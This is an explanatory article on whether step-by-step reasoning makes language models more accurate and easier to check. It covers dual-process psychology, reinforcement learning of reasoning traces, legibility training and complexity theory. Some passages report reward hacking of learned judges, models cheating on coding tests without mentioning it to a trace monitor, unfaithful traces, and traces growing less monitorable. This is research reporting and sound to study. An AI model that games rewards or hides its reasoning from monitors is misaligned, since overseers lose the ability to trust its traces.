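# Slow thinking in language models: does step-by-step reasoning make answers more reliable and easier for users to check?

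## What slow thinking means for a language model

A language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Since 2024, developers have trained many of these models to write out a long series of intermediate steps before they answer. Researchers often liken this practice to the slow, deliberate thinking that psychologists call System 2. Its advocates claim that it makes answers right more often and that people can check the answers by reading the steps. Either claim could be true without the other. For example, a model could become more accurate while its written steps remained useless to a reader.

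In a well-known puzzle, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball. The task is to work out the price of the ball. *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (2026), a paper that uses the workings of language models to think about human judgement, describes two ways one model could respond. The model can answer at once, in which case the tempting continuation is 10 cents. Or it can first write that it will go step by step, write down two equations (the bat equals the ball plus $1.00; the two together equal $1.10), and then answer 5 cents. The second answer is right because if the ball costs *x*, the pair costs 2*x* + $1.00, so *x* is 5 cents.

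Hagendorff, Fabi and Kosinski (2022) measured this contrast in *Thinking Fast and Slow in Large Language Models*. They wrote 150 new puzzles of this kind, such as one about a potato and a camera costing $1.40 together, because the originals had probably appeared in the training data. GPT-3-davinci-003, an OpenAI model of the time, solved 5 percent of them with no added instruction and 28 percent when the researchers added "Let's use algebra to solve this problem." The tempting wrong answer fell from 80 to 29 percent of responses. Other wrong answers rose from 15 to 43 percent, mostly because the model set up the algebra badly or made mistakes working through it.

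A language model produces both kinds of answer in the same way. It reads and writes text in tokens, which are short words or pieces of words, and each new token takes one pass through the network. The intermediate text is called a *chain of thought*. A *reasoning model* is a language model that its developers have trained, usually by reinforcement learning (training by reward), to write a long chain of thought before answering. The full, unedited chain for one answer is its *trace*. Many products instead show a *reasoning summary*, a shorter text based on the trace. A single model often has both a *thinking mode*, in which it writes a trace first, and a *non-thinking mode*, in which it answers directly. *Test-time compute* is the computation a model uses to answer a question, as opposed to the computation used to train it.

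### Two systems, and what psychologists dispute

Keith Stanovich introduced the labels System 1 and System 2 in 1999 as neutral names for a contrast that a dozen or so theories of reasoning shared. Daniel Kahneman's book *Thinking, Fast and Slow* (2011) made them famous. *A Survey of Slow Thinking-based Reasoning LLMs* (Pan, Ji and colleagues, 2025) cites that book when explaining what "slow thinking" means in AI. System 1 is fast and automatic, as when you recognise your maths teacher's face. System 2 is slow and takes effort, as when you work out the square root of 19,163 to two decimal places.

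Both examples come from Frederick (2005), *Cognitive Reflection and Decision Making*, which also introduced the familiar use of the bat-and-ball puzzle as the first item of the Cognitive Reflection Test. The test has three short questions that each bring a wrong answer quickly to mind. Of 3,428 people who took it, most of them undergraduates, 33 percent got no item right and 17 percent got all three. In the margins of the answer sheets, Frederick often found "10 cents" crossed out next to "5 cents", and never the reverse, which is decent evidence that the wrong answer comes first even to some people who succeed. In the usual interpretation, System 1 produces the answer of 10 cents, and System 2 may or may not intervene.

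The theorists behind the distinction define it more narrowly than popular accounts do. In *Dual-Process Theories of Higher Cognition*, Evans and Stanovich (2013) prefer the term "Type 1 and Type 2 processes" to "systems", which wrongly suggests two particular places in the brain. They define Type 2 processing as thinking that draws on working memory (the small store in which people hold what they are currently thinking about) and lets a person consider a supposition without taking it as fact. Type 1 processes run on their own and do not need working memory. Evans and Stanovich treat whether a process is slow or fast, conscious or unconscious, and abstract or concrete as typical correlates that need not be present.

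Evans and Stanovich's evidence includes experiments on logic. In one set, 71 percent of people accepted an invalid argument with a believable conclusion (that some addictive things are not cigarettes), while only 10 percent accepted one with an unbelievable conclusion. When experimenters add time pressure or a second task that occupies working memory, people rely more on belief and reason less logically. Evans and Stanovich argue that if the added strain merely made the task harder, we would expect more guessing instead.

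Melnikoff and Bargh (2018) dispute this in *The Insidious Number Two*, arguing that nobody has ever shown that the supposed features of the two types (consciousness, efficiency, intention, control) go together. They were answering five dual-process theorists, including Evans and Stanovich, who had replied that the theory needs only one dividing feature. Melnikoff and Bargh object that a defining feature can't be used to predict anything if it correlates with nothing else, and they quote passages in which the same theorists list the correlated features anyway. Their objection is stronger against people who use the labels loosely than against Evans and Stanovich, who do predict correlations, though imperfect ones.

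De Neys (2023), in *Advancing theorizing about fast-and-slow thinking*, challenges another assumption, that intuition can't produce the right answer to a puzzle like bat-and-ball. In the experiments he reviews, people give a first answer under time pressure or while memorising something, then have time to reconsider. Those who end up right were often right the first time. In one large study across many such tasks, limiting people's chance to deliberate lowered accuracy only from 62 to 52 percent. Hagendorff and colleagues found something similar in GPT-4. When they told it to give the shortest possible answer and no reasoning, it still solved 88 percent of their puzzles, compared with 95 percent when it reasoned in steps.

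Psychologists on both sides of De Neys's argument agree that deliberate thinking is not correct by definition. Evans and Stanovich call the belief that it is perhaps the most persistent fallacy about their field. Intuition does well when long practice has supplied useful cues, and deliberation can produce its own biases. Yet the literature on language models tends to adopt the belief that these psychologists reject. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *From System 1 to System 2*, describe System 2 as "resulting in more accurate and rational decisions" and say that reasoning models closely mimic it. Calling a model's reasoning System 2 in this sense assumes that it makes answers more accurate, which still needs to be tested.

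### How far the analogy carries over

The comparison is accurate in two respects. A model in thinking mode does more computation, because a 1,000-token trace takes about a thousand extra passes through the network. The computation is also serial, since each pass uses the output of earlier passes. Hagendorff and colleagues describe a single pass as one automatic wave in one direction, with no opportunity to go back and re-examine a starting assumption. The written trace provides that opportunity. It works as an external memory, like the notepad a person uses for long division, and keeps partial results available for later passes. Mistakes also remain in the trace, and Ji, Li and colleagues (2025) warn in *A Survey of Test-Time Compute* that errors in the intermediate steps can accumulate until the final answer is wrong.

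Ji and colleagues classify models by what they write. System-1 models respond directly, while System-2 models generate explicit intermediate steps. This distinction is usable as a description of behaviour, but problems arise when people assume that the rest of the psychological theory also applies to models. Hagendorff and colleagues caution that they do not mean to equate human and model processes.

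The comparison with human thinking is weaker when it comes to effort. In people, Type 2 thinking draws on a limited mental resource, which is why memorising digits interferes with it. A model has no obvious counterpart. Each token takes roughly the same computation whether it completes a greeting or a proof, and the model can still read everything it has written, word for word, up to the limit on how much text it can take in. Current models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have a "reasoning effort" setting that runs from none to high, according to *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents* (2026). The setting mainly changes how much the model writes, and only loosely. *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (2026) found the control so indirect that it measured the thinking a model actually did instead of relying on the amount requested.

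A dial of this sort looks more like what Evans and Stanovich call *modes* than a switch between two types of process. Modes are the more careful and more casual styles in which a person can do the same Type 2 thinking. *A Theory of Appropriateness* goes further and describes human deliberation, too, as the same pattern-completing process that produces intuitions, run over a longer chain.

Self-monitoring is also unproven. Traces are full of words such as "Wait", "Hold on" and "Alternatively", which Li and colleagues read as signs of careful checking. These words show only that the model has learned to write the way people do when they check their work. It takes separate evidence to show that an actual error prompted them and that the text that follows corrects it. Psychology doesn't have a ready explanation of self-monitoring either. De Neys points out that a person would need to have already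 worked out the considered answer to notice that a hunch conflicts with it, and he finds the traditional theories circular on this point.

The analogy with slow thinking also suggests introspective access, the idea that a trace reports what went on inside the model, but there is evidence against assuming this. *The Long Road to the Same Answer* summarises earlier findings that written explanations can rationalise an answer produced by an unmentioned cue, and that reasoning models mention the hints that swayed them only in a minority of cases. The paper itself does not examine the contents of traces. It considers whether longer traces reduce bias, as they should if they functioned like System 2 thinking in the popular picture. On the whole, its results cast doubt on that comparison.

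### The two claims and their parts

*Reliability* is how far someone can depend on an answer, and it has three parts. *Accuracy* is the share of answers that are right. *Calibration* is how closely stated confidence matches the share of right answers. If a model is well calibrated, about 80 of every 100 answers it gives with 80 percent confidence are right. *Abstention* is declining to answer or saying that the answer is not known.

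The number of right answers and the number of wrong answers can vary independently, because a model can decline to answer. Suppose one model answers all of 100 questions and gets 70 right, while another declines 20 and gets 68 of the remaining 80 right. The first model gets two more questions right, but it also gives 30 wrong answers, compared with 12 from the second. Some of those wrong answers will be *hallucinations*, false statements that a model presents as fact. A user who can't check the answers might reasonably prefer the second model, but a test that counts only right answers would rank the first higher.

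*Reviewability* is how well a person can use what the model shows to tell a right answer from a wrong one, without spending more effort than it's worth. The argument that visible steps make answers reviewable depends on three conditions. The steps have to be *faithful*, meaning that they show what led the model to its answer. They have to be *legible*, meaning that the reader can follow them. And seeing them has to make the reader check more and judge better.

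Reviewability requires *discrimination*, the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. A person who sees pages of fluent reasoning may instead become more inclined to accept any answer. This *acceptance bias* raises the number of right answers accepted along with the number of wrong ones. *Overreliance*, the acceptance of wrong answers, then gets worse even as the user feels better informed.

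Faithfulness can matter less when a reader treats a trace as an argument for the answer rather than a report of how the model reached it, because the reader can test an argument without knowing where it came from. In the bat-and-ball puzzle, the two items cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball. Suppose a trace gives $1.00 for the bat and 10 cents for the ball because they add up to $1.10. A reader who subtracts finds a difference of only 90 cents and can reject the answer, whether the trace produced it or it was already determined before the model wrote the first word. Mathematicians check published proofs in the same way, though a proof seldom records how its author found it.

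Checking a trace step by step works where the reader can test each step on its own, by doing the sum, running the code or looking up the quotation. But a trace might recommend one job applicant over another for "stronger communication skills" when the deciding factor was the applicant's name. Each line may be defensible, so the reader would find no error. For judgements of that kind, a reviewer would mainly want the trace to report the model's reasons faithfully, and a well-argued but unfaithful trace could do harm.

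### From scratchpads to reasoning models

Researchers were getting models to write out steps well before anyone sold a reasoning model. In 2021, Maxwell Nye and colleagues trained models to write the intermediate results of a calculation, such as a long addition, in a "scratchpad" before giving the final result. In 2022, Jason Wei and colleagues at Google got models to produce steps without further training by putting a few worked examples in the prompt. With this method, called chain-of-thought prompting, the user still had to ask for the steps. Ji and colleagues treat it as the start of explicit System-2 behaviour in language models, though a weak form.

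OpenAI trained o1, released in September 2024, to write a long chain of thought without being prompted. The Chinese company DeepSeek followed in January 2025 with DeepSeek-R1, which anyone could download and study. By late 2026, developers train the leading models to reason at length before they answer, and whoever calls the model can cap the length of this reasoning or, in many cases, turn it off.

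## How models are trained to reason in steps

Prompting a model for steps doesn't change the model. The prompt doesn't need to include worked examples, since Kojima and colleagues, also in 2022, used only the sentence "Let's think step by step". With or without examples, the model draws on patterns it learned from text that people wrote. Later methods train the model to write steps without being asked. They differ mainly in what the developer rewards, and that choice matters a good deal to anyone who wants to read the steps.

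### Learning from worked solutions

The most direct way to train a model to reason in steps is supervised fine-tuning. A developer collects questions with written-out solutions and adjusts the model to give a high probability to each successive token of those solutions. Good solutions are expensive to write. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) adds that copying human solutions limits a model to what those solutions contain, and that people often leave out the reflection and checking that a model would benefit from learning.

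A model can also write its own training solutions, as Zelikman and colleagues showed in *STaR* (2022), short for Self-Taught Reasoner. They prompted a model with a few examples, had it attempt many problems, and kept its rationale wherever the final answer was right. For the problems it got wrong, they gave the model the correct answer and asked for a rationale that led there. They then fine-tuned the model on both sets of rationales and repeated the cycle. According to *Towards System 2 Reasoning in LLMs* (2025), the filter requires correct answers but no human-written rationales for the problems the model attempts.

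Because the filter checks only the answer, it lets through bad reasoning that reaches the right answer by luck. If a model guesses on 100 yes-or-no questions, about 50 worthless rationales will pass. Zelikman and colleagues left this as an open problem. Their method also needs a model that already does better than chance, and GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, could not begin to improve this way even on arithmetic. When the model writes a rationale after seeing the answer, it is justifying a conclusion it already has, and fine-tuning teaches it to present such justifications as the reasoning that led to the answer.

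### Rewarding the steps or the answer

A developer can also grade each step. In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022), Uesato and colleagues compared this with grading only the final answer. Feedback on the answer alone was enough to keep wrong final answers low, and it needed less labelling. Feedback on the steps, or something that approximated it, helped reduce wrong steps. As a rule of thumb, they suggest rewarding the answer when there is a reliable and complete way to grade it, and the steps otherwise. They mention education as a field where the steps matter in themselves. The steps also matter to a user who wants to check an answer by reading them.

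Lightman and colleagues (2023) also had people grade each step of mathematical solutions. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) call this method expensive in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*. Cost is one reason the best-known method for training reasoning models rewards only the answer. Another is the risk of *reward hacking*. Grading steps at scale usually requires a second neural network as the judge, and the model being trained can learn to write text that this judge scores too highly. For this reason, DeepSeek did not use neural networks to judge answers or steps when training on maths, code and logic.

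DeepSeek used a learned reward model to score helpfulness on general tasks and saw reward hacking, with the scores rising while the model being trained got worse at competitive programming. It therefore used this kind of reward only in the last 400 steps of training. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), even that was feasible only because the earlier stages had already made the model's reasoning solid.

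### Reinforcement learning on checkable answers

DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a model that had learned only to predict text, without fine-tuning it on worked solutions. DeepSeek used a short template to instruct the model to put its reasoning between one pair of tags and its answer between another. A program then scored each output. For maths, it compared the final answer with the known one, and for coding problems, it ran the model's code against test cases. The model also received an equally weighted reward for using the tags correctly.

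For each question the model writes a group of outputs (16 in DeepSeek's case), and the training algorithm compares them with one another. The algorithm is *group relative policy optimisation*, or GRPO. If output *i* receives reward rᵢ, its *advantage* is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r)) / std(r)

where the mean and the standard deviation are those of the whole group's rewards. Suppose the model writes 8 outputs, and 2 of them are right and get a reward of 1, while the other 6 get 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.433. Each right output gets (1 − 0.25) / 0.433, about +1.73, and each wrong one gets (0 − 0.25) / 0.433, about −0.58. Training then makes the right outputs more probable and the wrong ones less probable, in proportion to these numbers.

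If only one of the 8 had been right, its advantage would have been +2.65, so rare successes count the most. If all 8 are right or all 8 are wrong, every reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing from the question. The method therefore needs problems the model solves only some of the time.

The formula gives one number per output, and an output can be thousands of tokens long. The probability of an output is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so its logarithm is a sum with one term for each token. To raise the probability of a right output, training applies the same multiplier, +1.73 in this example, to every term in that sum. If a right output follows a dead end for 300 tokens and then solves the problem in another 200, the dead end gets the same multiplier as the solution. In a wrong output, the correct steps before the mistake get the same −0.58 as the mistake.

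This is less crude over many samples than it looks in one. If text appears in the same share of right and wrong outputs, the pushes on it cancel, since two of +1.73 offset six of −0.58. Text that tends to lead to right answers becomes more common, but a useless passage that doesn't harm the answer can stay in the trace indefinitely. An older algorithm, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), can treat tokens differently because it trains a second network to estimate, from each point in the text, how well the output will turn out. DeepSeek dropped that network because it takes a lot of memory and is hard to train when the only reward comes at the end.

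DeepSeek trained R1-Zero for 10,400 steps, with 512 outputs per step. Its score on AIME, an American high-school maths competition, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent. The outputs also grew much longer, although DeepSeek did not reward length. Words such as "wait", "mistake" and "check" became five to seven times as common. "Wait" was almost absent early in training, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and surged after step 8,000.

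*DeepSeek-R1* describes this as reflection that the model developed by itself, but there are reasons for caution. DeepSeek had already trained DeepSeek-V3-Base on a lot of maths and code, and on web pages containing answers by OpenAI's models, so reinforcement learning may have mostly made an existing way of writing more common. DeepSeek also doubled the output length limit at step 8,200, close to when "wait" surged, and both output length and accuracy jumped at that point.

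### What a reward for the answer leaves out

DeepSeek deliberately put no constraints on the content of the reasoning. The scoring program checks only the answer and the tags, so a trace can be unreadable or false and still get full marks. Suppose a trace for the bat-and-ball puzzle reads, "The bat costs $1.00, a tenth of this is 10 cents, and half of 10 cents is 5 cents." The reasoning is nonsense, but 5 cents is the right answer, so the trace gets the same score as correct algebra would.

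Training on many problems does select against that recipe, because it fails when the numbers change. If the pair costs $2.30 and the bat costs $2.00 more than the ball, the recipe gives 10 cents, but the ball costs 15. The reward therefore favours computation that works in general, but it doesn't reward the model for describing that computation truthfully or in a way that a reader could follow.

R1-Zero's reasoning traces were hard to read, and some switched between English and Chinese partway through. DeepSeek thinks the switching probably happened because the base model's training text was mostly in those two languages. Training did not penalize mixing them as long as the answer was right.

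DeepSeek took several measures against this when it trained DeepSeek-R1, the model meant for users. It first fine-tuned the base model on thousands of examples of conversational reasoning. According to *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025), these included R1-Zero traces that human annotators had corrected. DeepSeek then ran reinforcement learning again with an additional *language-consistency reward*, equal to the share of words in the trace that are in the target language. For example, if a trace for an English question has 1,000 words and 900 are English, the reward is 0.9.

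DeepSeek tested the language-consistency reward separately on a model with 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a model). Without the reward, language mixing got gradually worse during training. With it, the language stayed consistent, accuracy on maths was about the same, and accuracy on coding fell slightly. However, the reward only keeps the trace in one language, and a trace written entirely in English can still be impossible to follow.

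It is harder to tell how much the whole set of measures reduced accuracy, because DeepSeek changed several things at once. The table gives the percentage of right answers at four stages on two high-school maths contests (AIME and the Chinese CNMO), a test of PhD-level science (GPQA Diamond) and a coding test (LiveCodeBench).

| Stage | AIME 2024 | CNMO 2024 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
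| R1-Zero | 77.9 | 88.1 | 75.8 | 50.0 |
| Base model after conversational examples | 59.0 | 58.0 | 66.1 | 57.5 |
| After reinforcement learning with the language reward | 74.0 | 73.9 | 70.7 | 63.5 |
| Final DeepSeek-R1 | 79.8 | 78.8 | 71.5 | 65.9 |

The model trained only on the conversational examples scored almost 19 points below R1-Zero on AIME, which DeepSeek attributes to the small number of examples. Later training closed that gap, and the final model is well ahead of R1-Zero on coding, but it still trails by about 9 points on the Chinese contest and 4 on science. These remaining gaps may come partly from the more readable style and partly from training on general tasks such as writing.

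### Passing traces on to other models

Partway through this process, DeepSeek used its model to build about 800,000 training examples, of which about 600,000 were reasoning problems. For these, it kept only outputs with correct answers and discarded traces with mixed languages, long paragraphs or blocks of code. For many of the other examples, it prompted a model to think in short paragraphs and a conversational tone. The chatty manner of R1's traces ("Hmm, okay, let me break this down") is therefore partly a result of DeepSeek's style choices, and isn't evidence that the traces show the model's actual thinking.

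DeepSeek then fine-tuned six smaller models, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters, on the same examples. Training one model to reproduce another's outputs is called *distillation*. DeepSeek reports that the smaller models reasoned better than the ordinary instruction-trained versions. The examples averaged more than 5,300 tokens, and the smaller models learn to imitate all of that text, including the larger model's style of presentation.

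One commenter in the forum discussion *Are models like Opus 4.6 doing a similar thing to o1/o3* suggests that the traces of Anthropic's Claude models read fairly naturally because Anthropic used to shape its models' traces during training and fine-tuned newer models on data from the older ones. The commenter says Anthropic has since stopped shaping the traces. This is an outsider's inference, though the mechanism is plausible.

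A developer can train a strong reasoning model without another company's reasoning traces. Microsoft AI (2026) trained MAI-Thinking-1 with reinforcement learning and without distillation from third-party models, and the model scored 97.0 percent on AIME 2025.

### Training for readable reasoning

To test how rewarding only correct answers affects readability, Kirchner and colleagues at OpenAI trained models from the GPT-4 family on grade-school maths. The solutions grew longer and worked through each problem in several ways. Late in training they became largely unintelligible, even though the answers were still right. Contractors who had 45 seconds to judge each solution did noticeably worse with these than with solutions from before the training.

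Kirchner and colleagues then set up a game between a small model, the *verifier*, and a larger one, the *prover*. The verifier learns to predict whether a solution is right. The prover plays one of two roles, chosen at random. In the helpful role, it earns the most for right solutions that convince the verifier. In the sneaky role, it earns the most for wrong solutions that convince the verifier. After each round, the researchers train a new verifier on solutions from the earlier rounds, so it becomes harder to fool. The ideal result has two properties:

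- *Completeness*: the helpful prover's solutions are always right, and the verifier accepts them.
- *Soundness*: the verifier rejects every wrong solution, including those that a sneaky prover designed to fool it.

By the end of training, the helpful prover was much more accurate than at the start, and contractors could judge its solutions about as well as those from before training. It was still less accurate than the model trained only for right answers, a loss that Kirchner and colleagues call a *legibility tax*. In *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, Kim and Lee (2026) put the helpful prover's accuracy at 60 percent, compared with 80 percent for the other model.

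The method worked when the verifier was trained with between about a thousandth and a sixtieth of the computation used to train the prover. With a verifier as large as the prover, the solutions were accurate but hard for people to judge, so people may be unable to check solutions that a strong model can. Contractors also became worse at spotting errors in the sneaky prover's solutions as the rounds went on, although Kirchner and colleagues warn that this part of the study was a pilot with design flaws.

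Kim and Lee avoid the loss of accuracy by using two models. They first train a *solver* only to get right answers. A *translator* then rewrites each solution for a small verifier while keeping the solver's answer. In their test on grade-school maths, the solver got 57.0 percent right by itself and 56.9 percent with the translator, while their version of the original game reached only 22.3 percent. The comparison may be somewhat unfair because, as Kim and Lee acknowledge, the original game's prover had no chance to reason before writing its proof, which could be another main cause of its loss of accuracy.

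Kim and Lee call a translator faithful if its final answer matches the solver's, which happened 99.8 percent of the time. This requirement is much weaker than faithfulness in a trace, because the rewritten solution can take a completely different route from the solver's. The rewritten solution may still help a reader who wants an argument to check. But when the solver is wrong, a faithful translator has to argue for the wrong answer, and the reader has to rely on the flaw being visible. Kim and Lee noticed that the rewritten solutions became shorter and more structured, but they did not test them on human readers.

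Other researchers use a language model to judge readability. *ReFIne* (2025), a framework for more trustworthy reasoning models, uses QwQ-32B to decide which of two traces is easier to follow. Its instructions are to look for a clear plan, smooth transitions and little repetition, and to ignore whether the maths is correct, so a tidy trace with a false step could easily win.

Results like these are hard to compare because researchers mean different things by legibility. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026) lists several earlier definitions: whether a weak verifier can reject bad answers, whether a person can follow the trace, and whether the text contains meaningless passages. It adds that a trace can be coherent from line to line and still skip a step that only a strong model could fill in. How much accuracy a developer gives up for readable reasoning therefore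 depends on which kind of legibility the developer wants.

### Rewarding the trace or leaving it alone

Rewarding traces directly is the obvious way to improve them, but the model may learn to write traces that score well without changing its behaviour. For example, if a judge takes points off whenever a trace mentions cheating on a coding test, the model can get those points back by cheating without mentioning it.

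In 2025, DeepSeek trained a model using a helpfulness judge that evaluated only the final response, to interfere less with the reasoning, and a harmlessness judge that evaluated the reasoning as well.

Anthropic has accidentally exposed traces to the reward. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* reports that this happened in about 8 percent of the training episodes for Claude Mythos Preview, and that it was at least the second independent incident of its kind. According to a news item on the brokerage site Webull, Anthropic later disclosed a similar leak in at least 2.7 percent of episodes for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and introduced controls meant to bring the figure below 0.1 percent. These percentages measure how often the trace affected the reward, but not how much the traces changed as a result.

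Traces can also become harder to read without anyone intending it. Anthropic describes the reasoning text of Mythos 5 as somewhat denser and harder to interpret than that of earlier models. The forum post *The unintelligibility is ours* notes that OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.3-Codex reports more language mixing than in previous models. It also notes that published snippets from GPT-5 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max use words such as "marinade" and "illusions" oddly.

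OpenAI trains its models to reason through reinforcement learning and says that keeping their reasoning traces useful for monitoring is a core goal of its research. But the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra's traces are shorter and less informative than those of GPT-5.6 Sol, and more often empty or nearly empty. Astra is also better at controlling what it writes in its traces. When OpenAI gave it instructions about the trace, such as to use only lowercase letters, it complied in 60.9 percent of traces between 750 and 1,250 tokens long, compared with 16.1 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI says it will not let monitoring decline further beyond a certain limit unless it has new ways to show that its models are aligned.

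## What extra written steps can add in theory

A long trace takes more time and money to produce, but computational theory gives one reason to expect better answers from it. On some kinds of problem, a model that answers directly will fail once the problem is large enough, regardless of its training, while a small model that writes out steps can succeed.

### Why one pass is not enough

Nearly all current language models are *transformers*, networks that send text through a fixed stack of layers. Each layer computes new numbers for every token from what the layer below computed for that token and the ones before it. The number of layers therefore limits how many steps of computation can build on one another. He, Fan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Ceiling of a Task* that a longer question gives the network more computation to do in parallel, but no more layers to do it in.

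Writing a token lifts this limit because the first layer of the next pass can then use a result that took every layer of the previous pass to compute.

Suppose five people, A to E, sit in seats 1 to 5 and then keep swapping seats. A model could write the seating after each swap:

| Swap | Seating afterwards |
|---|---|
| (start) | A B C D E |
| Seats 1 and 2 | B A C D E |
| Seats 2 and 5 | B E C D A |
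| Seats 1 and 5 | A E C D B |
| Seats 3 and 5 | A E B D C |

Each line follows from the line above it and one swap, so no line gets harder to write as the list grows. A model that answers directly has to do all the work inside its layers. It can combine the swaps in pairs, then combine the pairs, and so on, which takes 6 rounds for 64 swaps and about 10 for 1,000. But each round uses up layers, and the number of layers stays the same however long the list is.

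Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, trained small transformers on a puzzle of this type, with arbitrary rearrangements of five items instead of swaps. Without written steps, accuracy mostly stayed at about 20 percent, the same as guessing one item out of five. Using the intermediate arrangements as extra training targets, without letting the model read them back, didn't solve the puzzle either. The benefit of written steps therefore came from reusing them, and not just from the extra information during training.

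He and colleagues tested whether models could track a series of rearrangements of five items, using the 60 rearrangements that an even number of swaps can produce. Without written steps, a two-layer model tracked about 8 rearrangements in a row, a four-layer model about 30, and an eight-layer model about 110. Four-layer models that wrote down every intermediate result got every answer right, even on the longest sequences, which had 128 rearrangements.

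### What the theorems say

Theorists express these limits by comparing transformers with circuits. *TC⁰* is the class of problems that circuits can solve with a fixed number of layers of simple gates and a total number of gates that grows no faster than some power of the input length. In a single pass, a transformer can solve only problems in this class if the precision of its internal numbers grows no faster than the logarithm of the input length. *NC¹* contains TC⁰ and lets the number of layers grow with the logarithm of the input length. The seating puzzle is among the hardest problems in NC¹. Most theorists believe that some problems in NC¹ are outside TC⁰, but nobody has proved it.

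On that assumption, Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Revealing the Mystery behind Chain of Thought*, proved that a transformer can't directly evaluate large enough arithmetic expressions or solve large enough systems of linear equations unless its width grows faster than any power of the problem's size. They also constructed transformers of constant width that solve both tasks by writing steps in ordinary mathematical notation, with five layers for arithmetic and four for equations. To keep the proofs simple, they did all the arithmetic modulo a prime number.

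How much a model gains depends on how many steps it writes. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, worked this out for an input of length *n*:

| Number of steps | What a transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| Proportional to log *n* | Slightly more at best |
| Proportional to *n* | Anything a machine with a fixed number of states can solve, including the seating puzzle |
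| Any power of *n* | Exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in a number of steps bounded by a power of *n* |

For an input of 1,000 tokens, log *n* is only about 10. The survey *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026) lists a tighter result for when the number of steps grows as log *n*, in which the model stays within TC⁰. Merrill and Sabharwal's positive results assume an idealised form of attention (the mechanism a transformer uses to draw on earlier tokens) and a small change to how the network rescales its numbers. Their upper limits hold without these assumptions. They add that it is probably impractical to run a large model for a number of steps that grows as a high power of *n*.

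Li and colleagues proved a related result by having a transformer simulate a circuit in its written steps, one gate at a time. The model writes down each gate's output and looks it up when a later gate needs it, so a circuit with *T* gates takes *T* steps. Their transformers round every calculation to a fixed number of digits, as real ones do. However, the proof allows a different transformer for each input length, whereas a single real model has to handle all lengths.

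These proofs show that a suitable transformer exists, but training may never find it. He and colleagues instead prove a limit that applies to any transformer, however it was trained. If the finished chain is replaced with text that doesn't depend on it, such as a row of dots, accuracy can't exceed what a fixed number of passes could achieve on that task. When they tried this on their small models, accuracy fell from 100 percent to between 1.5 and 1.9 percent, about the same as guessing one of 60 options. The theorem needs no unproven assumption, but the claim that nothing better than guessing is possible on this puzzle does, because proving it outright would also prove that NC¹ is larger than TC⁰.

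### How many steps a task needs

Developers would like shorter traces, but newer results limit how much they can be shortened. Amiri, Huang and colleagues (2025) proved in *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers* that deciding whether a string of 0s and 1s contains an even number of 1s, a task called *parity*, takes a number of steps that grows at least in proportion to the string's length. The same holds for finding a median and for working out the middle digit of a product. Their proofs don't depend on unproven conjectures about circuits, but they assume that each attention head (one of the network's units for looking up earlier tokens) looks at exactly one position. The bounds also concern the worst case, so typical inputs might need fewer steps.

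*Reasoning about Reasoning* (Tomlinson, Schnabel and colleagues, 2026) makes a different simplifying assumption, that only a limited amount of information can flow from the earlier part of a text to the later part while the model produces one token. Under this limit, deciding whether a string has more 1s than 0s, or whether a route connects two points in a network, takes a number of steps at least proportional to the size of the input. Other tasks need fewer steps. Following a trail of *k* pointers through a list takes at most *k* steps, however long the list is.

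Parity takes a number of steps proportional to the input size in Amiri and colleagues' model but a single step in Tomlinson and colleagues' model, so an exact bound shouldn't be read as a fact about real systems. Both sets of results show that, for some tasks, any fixed cap on the length of reasoning will fail once the input is large enough.

Tomlinson and colleagues found this pattern in GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model. On three tasks with up to 101 items, the model was almost always right at every level of reasoning effort, and its reasoning grew roughly in line with the size of the problem. With reasoning turned off, its accuracy quickly fell to chance as the problems grew. When the researchers had it write its steps in the answer instead, limits of 50 or 100 words hurt accuracy on the larger problems in two of the tasks, while 200 words were enough.

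Written steps can also help where a model could in theory do without them. Amiri and colleagues note that some transformers can in principle compute parity directly, but trained ones struggle to learn it on long strings unless they write out the intermediate results. Models in their experiments could write as few as about one in every three results and still succeed. In experiments by He and colleagues, models failed on the rearrangement puzzle if they skipped any intermediate results, even though a similar model could combine about 30 rearrangements in one pass.

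### Errors that compound

The main argument against long chains is that every extra step is another chance to go wrong. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) gives the usual formula. If each of *N* steps fails independently with probability ε, and the answer is right only when every step is right, then

P(right answer) = (1 − ε)ᴺ

If a model gets each step right 99 percent of the time, a chain of 100 steps succeeds 37 percent of the time, and a chain of 1,000 steps almost never does. If the model immediately catches and repairs 80 percent of its errors, the effective error rate falls to 0.2 percent per step. The chain of 100 steps then succeeds 82 percent of the time, but the chain of 1,000 succeeds only 14 percent.

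Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, solve the formula for the number of steps to show how small gains in accuracy per step let a model complete much longer tasks. A model with 99 percent accuracy per step has an even chance of completing 69 steps, while 99.9 percent accuracy raises that to 693. They also tested how many numbers a model could look up and add in a single response while getting at least 80 percent of the totals right. GPT-5 managed more than 2,100. If the formula held, that would mean about one error in 10,000 steps.

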